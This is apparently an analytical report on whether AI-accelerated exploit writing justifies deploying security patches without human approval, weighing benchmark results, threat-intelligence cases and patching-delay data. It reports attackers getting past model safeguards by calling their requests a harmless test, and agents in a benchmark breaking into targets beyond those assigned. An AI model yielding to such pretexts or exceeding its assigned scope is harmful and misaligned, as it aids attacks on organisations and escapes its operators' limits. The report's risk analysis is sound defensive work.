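| Wijayadi and colleagues | Old and new binaries | 1,000 model calls | 20 of 100 | 2 of those 20 | About $140, defences off |
| Wang and colleagues | Source code and a triggering input | 2 hours | 157 and 120 of 898 | 45 of the 157, 21 of the 120 | About $260 for GPT-5.5, defences off |
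| Shehada and Qian | Source code and the fix | $1,250 | Not tested | 17 of 38 triggered flaws | $1,692 |

One case from May 2026 was much faster, taking 51 minutes and one human intervention to get from a patch for Drupal, software that runs websites, to a working exploit. One success doesn't show how often such attempts fail, but attackers can try again after a failure. When Wijayadi and colleagues ran Codex three times on each of 20 tasks, it broke in on 11.7% of individual attempts, but at least one of the three attempts succeeded on 25% of the tasks.

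If a company tests each patch for seven to ten days before wider rollout, as Jones of Bayer described, an exploit would be ready long before the rollout whether it took 51 minutes or 14 hours. Owners of the Pixel phones, however, had nothing to approve until a fix was released, and the fixes that Shehada and Qian could trace to a release took a median of 181 days to arrive.

### Finding the flaw without a patch

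An attacker may not need the patch. An August 2026 report described an agent finding a flaw from only a rumour of it. The search for the PHP2Shell flaws began with little more than a hint, because the PHP team knew of the underlying problem but had found no way to exploit it. Calif's researchers began an audit with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026, and one of them identified an exploitable flaw on 11 August, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws that could affect 70% of websites* (2026). OpenAI's own researchers found the same flaw later that day.

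OpenAI had an interest in publicising this. Daniel Card, a consultant at Xservus, told ITPro that a human had decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004. Even so, the researchers took 12 days to do something the PHP team had not done in two years.

ExploitGym produced similar behaviour by accident. Mythos Preview got into 69 further targets, and GPT-5.5 into 90, through flaws other than the ones they had been assigned. Sometimes the agent found a more useful flaw nearby. In rarer cases it concluded that it could not exploit the assigned flaw and searched the program for a new one.

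The benefit of faster patching depends on how attackers use AI. Installing a patch at once helps customers a great deal if attackers mostly use AI to compare the patched and unpatched versions of a program. If they mostly use AI to find flaws that nobody has fixed, more attacks will begin as zero-days, before a patch exists, and prompt installation will help only against the attacks that come after the patch.

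### AI in real attacks

In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant did not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered by AI, or 1.3%. That is close to the 1.4% for flaws in general in the first half of 2026, though the two percentages are not strictly comparable. VulnCheck's count is also based on who found each flaw, so it does not measure how often attackers used AI. An attacker may have used AI to exploit a flaw that a person discovered, or exploited an AI-discovered flaw without AI.

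In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed the second login step on a popular administration tool, although the attacker still needed a valid password. Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, which included textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. Google thinks it may have discovered the exploit in time to prevent a mass attack. Since no patch existed, the criminals can't have worked backwards from one.

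The same report describes a case that matches premise 2 more closely, in which the North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to AI to analyse catalogued flaws and check demonstration exploits. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, managing such a collection of exploits would be impractical without AI. This is good evidence that AI lets a group keep more exploits ready, but weaker evidence that the group gets each one sooner.

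SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials in under six hours* describes a case from the September edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, subtitled *From Prompting to Autonomy*. An attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then assembled a team of AI agents there. The agents collected thousands of login credentials in under six hours and fixed their own technical problems along the way. The six hours cover planning the theft, building the tools and stealing the credentials. They don't show how soon an attack follows a patch, because the attacker was already inside before the agents started. A commentator in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity* called the case a "mass exploitation campaign in just six hours", which makes it sound like evidence about time-to-exploit.

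Google claims more broadly that attackers now use AI in "multiple stages of an attack lifecycle", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off for Cybercriminals*. Amazon's reports support this. CJ Moses of Amazon reported that from 3 October to 5 November 2026 the company's decoy servers received requests from AI agents used by criminals and running on ARTEX, a free security-testing framework. Amazon had earlier tracked a Russian-speaking attacker who used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Moses presents that case as an example of AI giving an unsophisticated attacker a wide reach.

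Defenders also cannot rely on the safety filters that stopped GPT-5.5. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) cites a report by The Information on largely automated attacks against 400 financial institutions in Latin America. The attackers used models from Anthropic, Moonshot and Elon Musk's AI company, and got around some safeguards by telling the models they were part of a harmless test.

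The best direct evidence for premise 2 is an attacker's system that Google described in November 2026, which automates every step from patch to attack. One system isn't enough to establish how many n-days attackers now exploit sooner, or how much sooner.

It is harder to tell whether AI played a part in the PHP attacks. Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the patch, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it was unclear how the attacker had learned of the flaws. AI may have found them, but a leak from the people preparing the fix is an equally good explanation. Once the patch was out, new exploits reached Amazon's decoys within hours. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours after it. Some attackers may have used AI to study the fix, but researchers were also publishing demonstration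 exploits that anyone could copy.

Fast exploitation doesn't by itself show that attackers used AI. In December 2025, Amazon saw groups linked to China trying to exploit a flaw called React2Shell within hours of its disclosure. Evidence of successful attacks also arrives late. According to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*, Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity confirmed that a PHP exploit had run code on a decoy server. Jamieson O'Reilly of the security firm Dvuln cautioned that the decoys had been set up to favour the attacker, and said that confirmed break-ins usually come to light only weeks or months later.

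### How much of the acceleration AI explains

The clearest acceleration in n-day attacks, which Mandiant recorded for 2023, came too early for AI to be a likely cause. Even Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model much stronger than those of 2023, exploited only 15 of the 898 flaws in ExploitGym, and none once the defences were on.

VulnCheck's figures up to June 2026 don't show an AI effect either, but they could hardly have done so yet, because Mythos Preview appeared only in April, Anthropic held back its general release, and the experiments with GPT-5.6 came later still. The evidence so far indicates that AI can do much of the skilled work of exploiting a published fix, at a price criminals can afford, and that some attackers have begun to use it for parts of that work. Wijayadi and colleagues write that the interval between a patch and practical exploitation "may shrink" as agents improve, but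 they note that their tests used old flaws and did not measure how quickly anyone could exploit a new patch.

Much depends on how soon attackers get models they can run without a vendor's filters. Mother Jones reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, have trailed the best closed models by about six to 12 months. If that continues, a model as capable as GPT-5.6 could be freely available by about mid-2027. Any effect on patching should then show up in the share of n-days exploited within a week of the patch, which was 29% in Mandiant's data for 2023.

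## Where the time between a patch and its installation goes

To stay ahead of attackers who exploit a flaw within a week of its patch, an organisation must find its affected machines, test the patch, install it and restart everything in less than seven days. According to premise 3, no organisation can do this reliably while the patch has to wait for a person's approval. To test that premise, we need to know how much of the time approval takes and whether the other steps would fit into a week without it.

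*Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) describes how an Australian state health agency schedules its patching. Staff have two days after a patch's release to download it and until the end of the first week to scan the servers and rank the flaws. Testing should end in the second week and installation in the fourth. Staff then have until the next monthly cycle to repair whatever the patches broke. The schedule includes no separate time for approval, so it has to fit around testing and installation.

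Kevin Jones of Bayer described a customary schedule of seven to ten days, including a trial on isolated machines. Vendors had told him that attackers now need only six hours and 40 minutes from a patch's release to exploit the flaw, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Mandiant's records for 2023 are a reason to doubt that this was typical, even if attackers have since become faster, because 71% of the flaws first exploited after a patch was released took more than a week to be exploited. If it were typical, removing the approval step would still not make Jones's schedule fast enough, because the trial alone takes longer than six hours and 40 minutes.

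### What Verizon's 43 days cover

The American telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly report on data breaches. According to its *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), the median time for organisations to fully patch a flaw in CISA's KEV catalogue was 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before. Organisations had fully patched 26% of these flaws, down from 38%.

The patching figures in Verizon's full report, the *2026 DBIR* (2026), come from more than 13,000 organisations that use vulnerability scanners, programs that check machines for known flaws. Verizon counted any flaw the scanners found that CISA had listed by the end of 2025, however old the flaw was. It called a flaw fully patched only if the organisation had fixed every affected copy. A company that had fixed 999 laptops out of 1,000 therefore fell in the same "partially remediated" group as a company that had fixed ten. Organisations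 had fixed no copies for 16% of the flaws, which leaves 58% in the partial group.

Verizon's 43-day figure appears to be the median of the median patching times at 10,597 companies. The count starts when a scanner detects the flaw, so it excludes any time between the patch's release and the detection. It probably also excludes every flaw that a company had not finished patching, since those have no completion date. Only 26% of flaws were fully patched, so the typical time to finish could be much longer than 43 days. Organisations also have more reason than usual to patch these flaws quickly, because attackers are known to use them.

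Premise 3 is right that patching is currently slow. Verizon does not measure approval time separately, but its figures give some reason to think that much of the delay has other causes. In the 58% of cases where organisations had fixed some copies, a person or a rule had already approved the patch for at least one machine. The remaining machines may have needed further approval, because a company can update its laptops freely but require approval for its servers. They may equally have been switched off, failed to install the patch, or been missing from the company's records, as the Equifax application was.

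*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that Qualys, which supplied some of Verizon's data, found a median time from detection to repair of nine days in 2025, and that this had not changed. Abbasi seems to count each affected copy separately, whereas Verizon's 43 days run until a company has fixed its last copy. The samples also differ, so the difference between the two figures isn't an exact measure. Still, it suggests that companies spend much of the 43 days on the last few machines, after patching many others.

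### Whether human approval sets the speed limit

Verizon also used more than a billion of Qualys's detection records to count how many flawed copies were still unpatched at the end of each week. Between 60% and 70% were still unpatched after seven days in every year from 2022 to 2025. Verizon suggested that this might be the "speed of light" for patching, a limit no organisation can beat.

Abbasi repeats the suggestion but adds a cause. He says the limit applies to any process bound by "human triage, change-windows, and approval gates" and presents this as Verizon's interpretation, but Verizon's passage does not mention approval. Qualys sells the automated patching that Abbasi recommends, so his explanation needs support from the data.

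Verizon's data don't fit well with a fixed limit on how much patching work people can do. The number of vulnerability records rose from 68.7 million in 2022 to 527.3 million in 2025, while the number of organisations stayed about the same. If organisations fixed 30–40% of the recorded vulnerabilities within a week in both years, they fixed roughly six to ten times as many in 2025. This doesn't prove that approvers kept up, because one approval can cover thousands of machines. The share fixed in the first week would also have stayed steady if about a third of the machines updated themselves and the rest waited for a monthly cycle.

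Tod Beardsley, who used to run the vulnerability response section at CISA, argues that teams who face one alert after another will inevitably miss some patches. He works for runZero, which sells tools for finding devices and flaws on a network, so his employer also gains from this explanation. But it fits better with what happened in 2025.

### More patches to install

In 2025, 35% of the copies of KEV flaws were still open after 28 days, compared with 27% in 2024. Verizon's percentages and totals imply that organisations fixed about 343 million copies within 28 days in 2025, up 59% from about 216 million in 2024, but the total number of copies rose by 78%. The median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to deal with, up from 11.

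The patching workload has kept growing. Axios reported that Microsoft fixed about 600 vulnerabilities in July 2026, a record. Microsoft combines many fixes in one update for each product, so customers didn't have to decide on each fix separately. But an update with more fixes changes more code, which gives testers more to check.

A modest rise in the number of patches can cause long delays even if everyone works as fast as before. A team that can handle ten patches a week keeps up when nine arrive each week. If 12 arrive, the backlog grows by two a week, and after ten weeks a new patch has 20 others ahead of it and waits two weeks before anyone looks at it.

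Dropping approval would shorten that queue only if approval were the slowest step. If the team can approve 50 patches a week but test only 10, patches will pile up before testing even if nobody has to approve them afterwards. Dropping approval would still help somewhat if the same people do both jobs, since they could spend the time saved on testing.

### What held up patches at a health agency

Dissanayake and colleagues studied patching delays at the Australian health agency, which had outsourced the security patching of the operating systems on its 1,500 servers to an American multinational. They analysed the minutes of the two organisations' patching meetings from October 2016 to May 2021, and sat in on 66 of the later meetings. Of 232 completed tasks, they excluded 43 for reasons such as missing dates. Of the remaining 189, 132 (about 70%) missed the agency's deadlines.

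Most of the late tasks had more than one cause. The researchers found 417 instances of nine causes. Poor coordination between people was the most common, at 24.9%, followed by information and other inputs arriving late, at 16.8%. More than half of the delays (54%) occurred during deployment, while testing and the checks after installation accounted for 15% each.

Many of the problems recorded in the minutes were ordinary. The teams kept no shared, up-to-date list of server details, so people had to ask for them and wait. Emails went missing. Testers sometimes spent a long time looking for an error before they realised the patch itself was faulty, and some systems had no test environment.

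Installation was even harder. Staff usually had a four-hour maintenance window, and sometimes a backup was running during it. One morning in May 2017, they had finished only 72.9% of the scheduled installations by 11:20 and had to arrange two more windows. In 2019, the organisation allowed no changes from 15 November to 3 December. Some patches would not install because a setting was missing, others needed several restarts, and a patch installed without restarting the server had no effect. After a repair, staff might watch the server for weeks to make sure the problem had not come back.

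Removing the approval step would not have shortened any of those delays. However, the study covers only two organisations, in a field where restarting a server can interrupt medical care. An office with a few hundred laptops would have fewer reasons to wait. The researchers' counts also measure how often each cause came up, not how many days it added. Testing accounted for far fewer late tasks than deployment, but late tasks in testing, scanning and ranking had the longest average delay, at 3.6 months. Some delays began before there was anything to install. In June 2020, for instance, staff began waiting for a Microsoft patch that had still not been released six weeks later.

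### How much of the delay was approval

Dissanayake and colleagues do not treat approval as a separate cause, so their percentages can't be used to calculate how much of the delay came from waiting for approval. Approval appears under at least three of their nine causes. Decisions had to pass through several teams, managers had to approve the monthly schedule, and hospitals and other customers had to agree to each period of downtime. The researchers call the wait for customers' approval a dominant reason for delays involving outside parties.

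Some of these waits were plainly too long. In May 2019, staff asked to move one server's maintenance window because a nightly backup was slowing the patching. Five weeks later, the business side had not replied. An upgrade of old versions of Internet Explorer should have taken a week but took 11 months. A price quote for the upgrade was awaiting approval on 7 September 2018, and on 19 October someone still had to confirm that it had been approved. Even if the wait for approval lasted all six of those weeks, the upgrade would have taken more than nine months without it.

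When the hospitals approved a patch, they were mainly deciding when a server could go down, not whether the patch was any good. Better testing, by people or by AI, would not show whether a ward needed the server at a given hour. A hospital could, however, agree once to a regular weekly window and let patches install in it by rule. This form of automated deployment would remove most of the waiting while leaving the hospital to choose the hours.

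The agency's practice is also evidence against the word "cannot" in premise 3. Its staff aimed to install high-risk patches within 48 hours and left the rest for the next cycle. They may not have met that target, but the agency evidently thought people could approve an urgent patch in under two days.

Hido Cohen's remark that most approval processes take more than nine hours just to convene is believable. The health agency held its patching meetings every two weeks. A patch that has to wait for such a meeting will wait a week on average before anyone discusses it, though the decision itself may take only five minutes. An organisation could avoid almost all of that wait by letting one person approve urgent patches by telephone, much as Murphy and Stone recommend.

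### Thirty days with and without approval

Removing approval can save much more time at one company than at another. Suppose two companies each take 30 days to install a patch and check that it works, and approval takes two of those days at the first company and 20 at the second.

| Stage | First company (days) | Second company (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the patch | 1 | 1 |
| Finding affected machines | 2 | 1 |
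| Ranking the patch against others | 1 | 1 |
| Testing | 7 | 2 |
| Approval | 2 | 20 |
| Waiting for a maintenance window | 12 | 3 |
| Installation and restart | 3 | 1 |
| Verification and repeat attempts | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 30 |
| Total without approval | 28 | 10 |

If both companies drop approval and every later step starts earlier by the same amount, the first saves two days and the second saves 20. The argument from speed is about companies like the second, and that company's approval process is indefensible. But it could get most of the benefit while keeping human approval. If its approvers answered within a day, the total would be 11 days, one day longer than with no approval.

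Neither company could install patches in under a week just by dropping approval. The first would have to shorten its testing and schedule more maintenance windows, because testing and waiting for a window take up 19 of its 30 days. The days saved would prevent an attack only if the attack would otherwise have happened on one of those days.

The simple subtraction can also be wrong, because maintenance windows open on fixed dates. At the first company, the patch is ready for approval at the end of day 11, the approver agrees at the end of day 13, and the window opens 12 days later, at the end of day 25. Without approval, the patch would wait 14 days for the same window, and the company would save no time. But if there had also been a window at the end of day 12, the two-day approval would have made the patch miss it, and dropping approval would have saved 13 days.

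The same thing can happen at the second company. If its only monthly installation window opens at the end of day 28, a patch that is ready on day 5 will wait until then whether or not someone has to approve it. The approvers may have taken 20 days because nobody needed an answer sooner. A company that measures only how long requests wait for approval could greatly overestimate what it would gain by removing the approver. It also needs to work out when it could have installed each patch if approval had been immediate.

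The health agency is more like the first company than the second, since it allows a week for testing and two for deployment. But its minutes show that some patches waited so long for approval that they missed a monthly cycle, so skipping approval would sometimes have saved several weeks. Verizon's figures could fit either company.

### Machines that cannot take a patch

Some machines go unpatched because no patch is available, so faster approval would not help them. Several of the health agency's critical medical services ran on legacy software that it could not easily replace. To keep these systems secure, the agency had to upgrade them, shut them down or arrange extended support so that the vendor would keep supplying patches. Each option was expensive or risky, and resolving a single system could take months. During that time, people had to make decisions about money and interruptions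 to care.

Nobody knows how many machines are in this position. In Verizon's records for 2025, the share of flawed copies still unfixed levels off at 9%, or about 47 million, and the company doesn't expect them to be fixed soon. Some of these copies may be on machines that can't take the patch, but others may be on forgotten servers or on machines whose owners have decided to accept the risk. Systems can also stay vulnerable when a patch is readily available. Wijayadi and colleagues note that almost two months after the disclosure of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, 3% of the encrypted sites among the web's million most popular were still vulnerable.

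Andrey Lukashenkov of Vulners told Infosecurity Magazine that ordinary laptops and vendor-managed software should update automatically where that is safe, while custom applications and the systems developers use to build software need case-by-case handling. He also advises organisations to assume that they have flaws nobody has reported yet, and to divide their networks so that an attacker who takes over one machine cannot easily reach the others. A hospital can use this kind of division to limit the risk from a server that will never receive another patch.

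## When faster deployment changes the outcome

Deploying a patch without human approval can get it installed days or weeks sooner, as it did for the two companies with 30-day schedules. According to premise 4, the patch would then arrive before an attack. Whether it does depends on when someone attacks that organisation, which can't be determined from patching records.

### One attack against one patch

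Count the days from the patch's release. Let E be the day on which an attacker first tries a working exploit on a given organisation. Let D be the day on which the organisation finishes installing the patch if it waits for approval, and G the number of days that approval adds. Without approval the patch is in place on day D − G, so removing approval stops the attack only if

D − G < E < D.

Removing human approval changes the outcome only if an attack comes after the patch would have been deployed without approval but before it would have been deployed with it. With or without approval, an earlier attack succeeds and the patch stops a later one. If a company takes 30 days to deploy a patch and approval takes two of them, removing approval helps only against an attack between day 28 and day 30. If approval takes 20 of the 30 days, removing it helps against any attack between day 10 and day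 30. Removing approval saves no time if the patch would wait for the same maintenance window anyway.

Nobody knows E in advance, so a manager has to work with probabilities. The benefit of removing approval is the chance of an attack by day D minus the chance of an attack by day D − G. Even a long approval delay does little harm if an attack is unlikely during those days.

### How soon the first attacks come

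VulnCheck records how long after CVE publication anyone first exploited each flaw on its list. Garrity gives the counts for the first half of 2026 and, in an earlier report, for 2025.

| First known exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before CVE publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| More than 31 days after | 548 (62%) | 304 (61%) |
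| Total | 884 | 495 |

The share of flaws first exploited within 1–31 days rose from 9% to 15%, and their number almost doubled, from an average of 40 per half-year in 2025 to 75. This supports the argument from speed, since an organisation that patched quickly enough could have fixed all of those flaws before anyone exploited them. But six months is a short period, and flaws would also move between the rows if vendors and researchers became quicker or slower to publish CVE entries.

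The 304 flaws that were exploited later are evidence against removing human approval. An organisation that installed those patches within 31 days of CVE publication had finished before anyone is known to have exploited the flaws, so approval made no difference. A slower organisation was at more risk, because attackers first used 156 of the 304 within a year of publication.

CVE entries are sometimes published after the patch, so customers may also have had time to fix some of the 116 flaws that were exploited on or before the day of publication.

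### Most victims are not the first

Faster patching can help with more than 15% of exploited flaws, because the counts record the first exploitation anywhere, whereas E is the date of the attack on one organisation. Attacks usually continue after the first one, as they did with SharePoint in 2025, so fast patching can still protect the later victims of a zero-day.

*Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) provides the best evidence on later victims. It draws on more than 500 reports about advanced persistent threats, which are skilled groups, many of them working for states, that pursue chosen targets over long periods. Of the 352 campaigns in its data, 162 exploited at least one known software flaw, and 119 of those used only flaws that were already public. Groups also exploited flaws that other groups had already used, often months after the first attack. In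 August 2014, for example, someone sent a Taiwanese ministry a malicious Word document that exploited a flaw with a CVE number from 2012.

The reports identified no software flaw used in the other 190 campaigns. Most of these campaigns relied on deceptive emails, which patching does little to stop even when it is fast.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) cites a 2023 report by the NCSC and Britain's National Crime Agency, which found that criminal use of exploits often surges soon after certain critical patches are released. In most cases, an exploit was widely available on criminal forums within a week. The same report estimated that 10% of devices may still lack a patch after four months, so criminals could still find vulnerable devices long after the initial surge.

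For flaws that set off such a surge, saving three days in the first week helps much more than saving three days in the fourth. A company that installs patches on day 30 would still be exposed to most of the surge if it removed a two-day approval step.

### The break-even condition

Even when removing approval would stop some attacks, it may let through more bad updates. Removing it pays if

Faster deployment reduces expected losses when the fall in the probability of a successful attack, multiplied by the loss from an attack, is greater than the rise in the probability of a bad update, multiplied by the loss from a bad update.

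Faster deployment lowers the probability of an attack by the chance that E lies between D − G and D. If an attack costs ten times as much as a bad update, approval is worth keeping only if it prevents more than ten bad updates for every attack it lets in. Approval also costs staff time, though usually little compared with a serious break-in.

For most patches, the expected gain from faster deployment is tiny. VulnCheck (2026) found that attackers had exploited about 1% of the 2025 CVEs by the end of that year, and the chance that they would use a given CVE against a given company was even lower. The case for removing approval is therefore much stronger for a few dangerous flaws than for patches in general.

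Automated and autonomous deployment bring the same benefit if they save the same number of days, but autonomous deployment can do much more harm because an AI system may also choose the wrong patch or write a bad one.

### Waiting for other people to find the bad patches

Researchers were weighing these risks long before AI could write exploits. The best-known early answer is a waiting period. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, reasoned that a patch becomes safer with age because other customers install it and report any faults. Meanwhile the danger of staying unpatched grows as more attackers obtain an exploit. They advised installing the patch at the earliest time t when

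p_fail(t) × e_recover + e_patch ≤ p_breach(t) × e_breach.

Here p_fail is the chance that the patch causes a failure, and p_breach is the chance of a break-in without it. The three costs are for recovering from a bad patch, applying the patch, and recovering from a break-in. If applying the patch costs almost nothing, the rule reduces to comparing the expected loss from a bad patch with the expected loss from a break-in.

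To estimate p_fail, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001. Of these, 112 had patches, and vendors had revised or withdrawn 20 of the patches (18%). Vendors took a median of 17.5 days to announce a problem with a patch, and the longest delay was 500 days. Years later Shostack, a co-author, summarized the result by saying that roughly one patch in six was replaced, mostly within about 30 days.

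A patch that was later revised had not necessarily harmed anyone. One Microsoft patch worked for four months, until a large Windows update conflicted with it, but the researchers counted it as bad for the entire six months before its revision. An approver in the first week could not have known about the conflict because the update did not yet exist.

Beattie and colleagues had no comparable data for p_breach and left each administrator to estimate it. They advised patching after either ten or 30 days because the curve of discovered faults flattened at those points. Those dates reflect when people noticed bad patches, without accounting for when attackers struck. They also rest on only 20 bad patches, and the researchers said that more data would have made the inference stronger. The median time to discover a fault was 17.5 days, so a ten-day wait would have exposed fewer than half of the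 faults.

The rule also has a mathematical problem. Total risk is not always lowest where the two curves cross, although Beattie and colleagues say it is. Suppose that on day 5 the expected loss from a bad patch is $1,000 and falling by $50 a day, while the expected loss from an attack is $400 and rising by $200 a day. The curves have not crossed, but waiting another day adds $150 to the total expected loss, so the administrator should install the patch now. The decision depends on how much risk the next day adds and removes, and the break-even condition treats the days spent on approval the same way.

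In a footnote, Beattie and colleagues admit that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it, because someone has to install a patch early for others to learn that it is faulty. If many organisations stopped requiring approval, the cautious ones would learn about faulty patches sooner, because those that installed them immediately would run into the faults first.

Ioannidis, Pym and Williams later modelled the trade-off in more detail. They treat each new patch as a shock to both the secrecy of an organisation's data and the availability of its systems, and use methods from economics to work out when a large organisation should update. As with the 2002 rule, an organisation using their model has to say how much it values avoiding each kind of harm.

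### Installing fewer updates

Di Tizio and colleagues used real attack histories to compare strategies for updating five programs (Microsoft Office 2016, Acrobat Reader, Flash Player, Adobe Air and the Java runtime) between January 2008 and January 2020. For each strategy, they worked out which versions a company would have had installed and how many of the campaigns in their data could have broken into the company.

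| Strategy | Updates installed | Campaigns that could succeed if the update came first | If the attack came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every update at once | 360 | 22.2% | 58.3% |
| Every update, after one month | 357 | 58.3% | 63.9% |
| Only after a published flaw, with one month's delay | 44 | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| Every update, after three months | 350 | 72.2% | 75.0% |
| Only after a published flaw, with three months' delay | 44 | 73.6% | 76.4% |

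The last two columns exist because many reports gave only the month of an attack. When an update and an attack fell in the same month, the researchers calculated the result twice, once assuming the update came first and once assuming the attack did.

Di Tizio and colleagues report in their abstract that waiting a month multiplies the odds of compromise by 4.9. The probability rises by a factor of only 2.6, from 22.2% (odds of 2 to 7) to 58.3% (odds of 7 to 5). All of these figures assume that the company is under attack. The researchers did not estimate how likely an attack is, which they call an unsolved problem.

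The top row matters most for the argument about approval. A company that updates at once is vulnerable to either 22.2% or 58.3% of the campaigns, depending on the order of events within a month. Companies that take less than a month fall between those figures. A three-day approval delay could therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, and the data are too coarse to show which.

The study gives clearer support for installing fewer updates. A company that acted only after a flaw was published, and then took a month to update, needed 44 updates in 12 years instead of 357. The share of campaigns it was vulnerable to was about three percentage points higher, which is well within the study's margin of error. With fewer than four updates a year, a person could examine each one without much of a backlog. But this result covers only five desktop programs, and a network firewall has different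 attackers and a different update history.

### Which assumptions AI changes

The ten-day wait made most sense when attackers were slow. Beattie and colleagues expected the danger to grow as amateurs acquired ready-made attack tools, and they cited Browne and colleagues' analysis of incident reports, in which exploitation peaked long after the patch was released. In the Android experiment, the AI agent took a median of 14 hours to write an exploit in the cases where it succeeded. At that speed, p_breach may rise sharply on the first day. Faster exploits don't help defenders discover bad patches sooner, though better testing might. The best time to patch machines that strangers can reach is therefore earlier.

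AI weakens the case for waiting until a flaw is published, because that strategy assumes publication comes soon enough to serve as a warning. If an agent needs only the old and new versions of a program to write an exploit, as in the tests by Wijayadi and colleagues, the exploit may be ready before a company that waits for a CVE entry has begun its month of preparation. Di Tizio and colleagues also suggest that rarely updated software may escape attacks on newly added code, but this is less of an advantage if an AI agent can cheaply search the old version for flaws.

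How much these changes matter depends on whether attackers use the new capability, and the timing records do not yet show that many do. A model can still show what would happen if many did.

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) models the race between patching and exploitation across all machines with a given flaw. It combines the time it takes to write a patch, to install it and to write an exploit. Based on data from older studies, it assumes that half the machines get a patch within about 100 days of its release. It concentrates on the 22% of flaws disclosed before a patch existed. In the baseline, the share of machines that are unpatched while an exploit exists peaks at 41% on day 55 and is still 8.5% after a year.

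In Lohn and Jackson's model, setting the time to write an exploit to zero exposed every machine with a newly disclosed flaw at once. Writing patches faster helped much less than installing them faster. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a one-page summary from CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the work, reports that if AI wrote both patches and exploits instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed on day 100 than without AI. The reason is slow installation. Under Lohn and Jackson's installation formula, about 50% of machines would still lack the patch by day 100, compared with about 3% if installation were five times faster.

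CSET also says in a summary that installing patches five times faster would cut the number of exposed computers on day 100 "by 400 percent". A number of computers can't fall by more than 100%, so this presumably means that exposure would be four or five times as high without the improvement. According to the same summary, peak exposure would fall by about 25%.

These results support faster installation, but removing approval makes installation five times as fast only where approval takes 80% of the time. The patch would arrive three times as fast at the company with a 20-day approval, but only about 7% sooner at the company with a two-day approval. Lohn and Jackson's model also leaves out bad updates, so it can't show whether removing approval would be worthwhile at either company.

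*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds another limit, the rate at which defenders discover flaws. In its mathematical model, the expected number of exploits stays finite only if the population of attackers grows more slowly than both discovery and patching. In one numerical example, AI speeds up both attackers and defenders. Patching keeps pace with the attackers but discovery does not, so the expected number of exploits still grows without bound. The example is not a forecast, but it shows how an organisation could patch faster and still be successfully attacked through flaws that defenders have not found.

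### An internet-facing server and a hospital device

Suppose a company runs a web server with a serious flaw, and a hospital has the same kind of flaw in a patient-monitoring station on its internal network. An attacker can try to exploit the server from anywhere but must get into the hospital's network to reach the monitoring station.

To compare different deployment times, we need the probability of attack by any given day. Shaffer and Voicu (2026), in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, convert a 30-day probability P into a daily risk. If the risk is the same every day, it equals −ln(1 − P) / 30. They argue that it usually falls as a flaw ages, and estimate how quickly from 1,362 entries in CISA's KEV catalogue. With their estimate rounded to 0.6, the chance of an attack by day t is

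1 − (1 − P)^((t/30)^0.6).

Shaffer and Voicu suspect that the real decline is steeper, because they left out zero-days and CISA lists flaws only after attacks have begun. Their data also show when flaws were added to the catalogue, not when attackers hit a particular organisation, so applying the formula to one server or monitoring station requires another assumption.

| Quantity | Server | Hospital device | Basis |
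|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a successful attack within 30 days if unpatched (P) | 10% | 0.1% | Assumed |
| Deployment time with approval (D) | 10 days | 30 days | Assumed |
| Approval delay (G) | 3 days | 10 days | Assumed |
| Decline of risk with age | 0.6 | 0.6 | Estimate by Shaffer and Voicu, assumed to apply |
| Loss from an attack | $1,000,000 | $5,000,000 | Assumed |
| Rise in the chance of a bad update without approval | 2 percentage points | 1 percentage point | Assumed |
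| Loss from a bad update | $100,000 | $500,000 | Assumed |
| Fall in the chance of an attack without approval | 1.0 percentage point | 0.022 percentage points | Calculated |
| Expected gain from removing approval | $10,000 | $1,080 | Calculated |
| Expected cost of removing approval | $2,000 | $5,000 | Calculated |

For the server, the chance of a successful attack is 5.3% by day 10 and 4.3% by day 7. Removing approval lowers the chance by one percentage point, which saves $10,000 on average if an attack costs $1 million. The additional bad updates cost $2,000 on average, so the company should remove approval for this patch. It would still gain if removing approval raised the chance of a bad update by nine percentage points.

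This result depends on the flaw being dangerous and the approval being slow. If the 30-day chance of attack on the same server were below about 2%, the expected gain would be less than $2,000 and approval would be worth keeping. If the approver answered in half a day and caught just as many bad updates, the patch would be in place after 7.5 days. Removing that half-day would save about $1,800 in expected attack losses but cost $2,000, so the company would do slightly better to keep the faster approver.

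Faster attacks can weaken the case for removing approval. Suppose the 30-day chance stays at 10% but more of the attacks come early, so that the 0.6 in the formula becomes 0.3. The chance of an attack by day 7 rises to 6.6%, and the saving from removing the three-day approval falls to $7,200 because more attackers get in while the company is still testing the patch. If AI instead doubled the 30-day chance to 20% without changing the timing, the saving would double to about $20,000. To judge whether AI strengthens the case, the company needs to know whether it is making attacks happen earlier or adding new ones.

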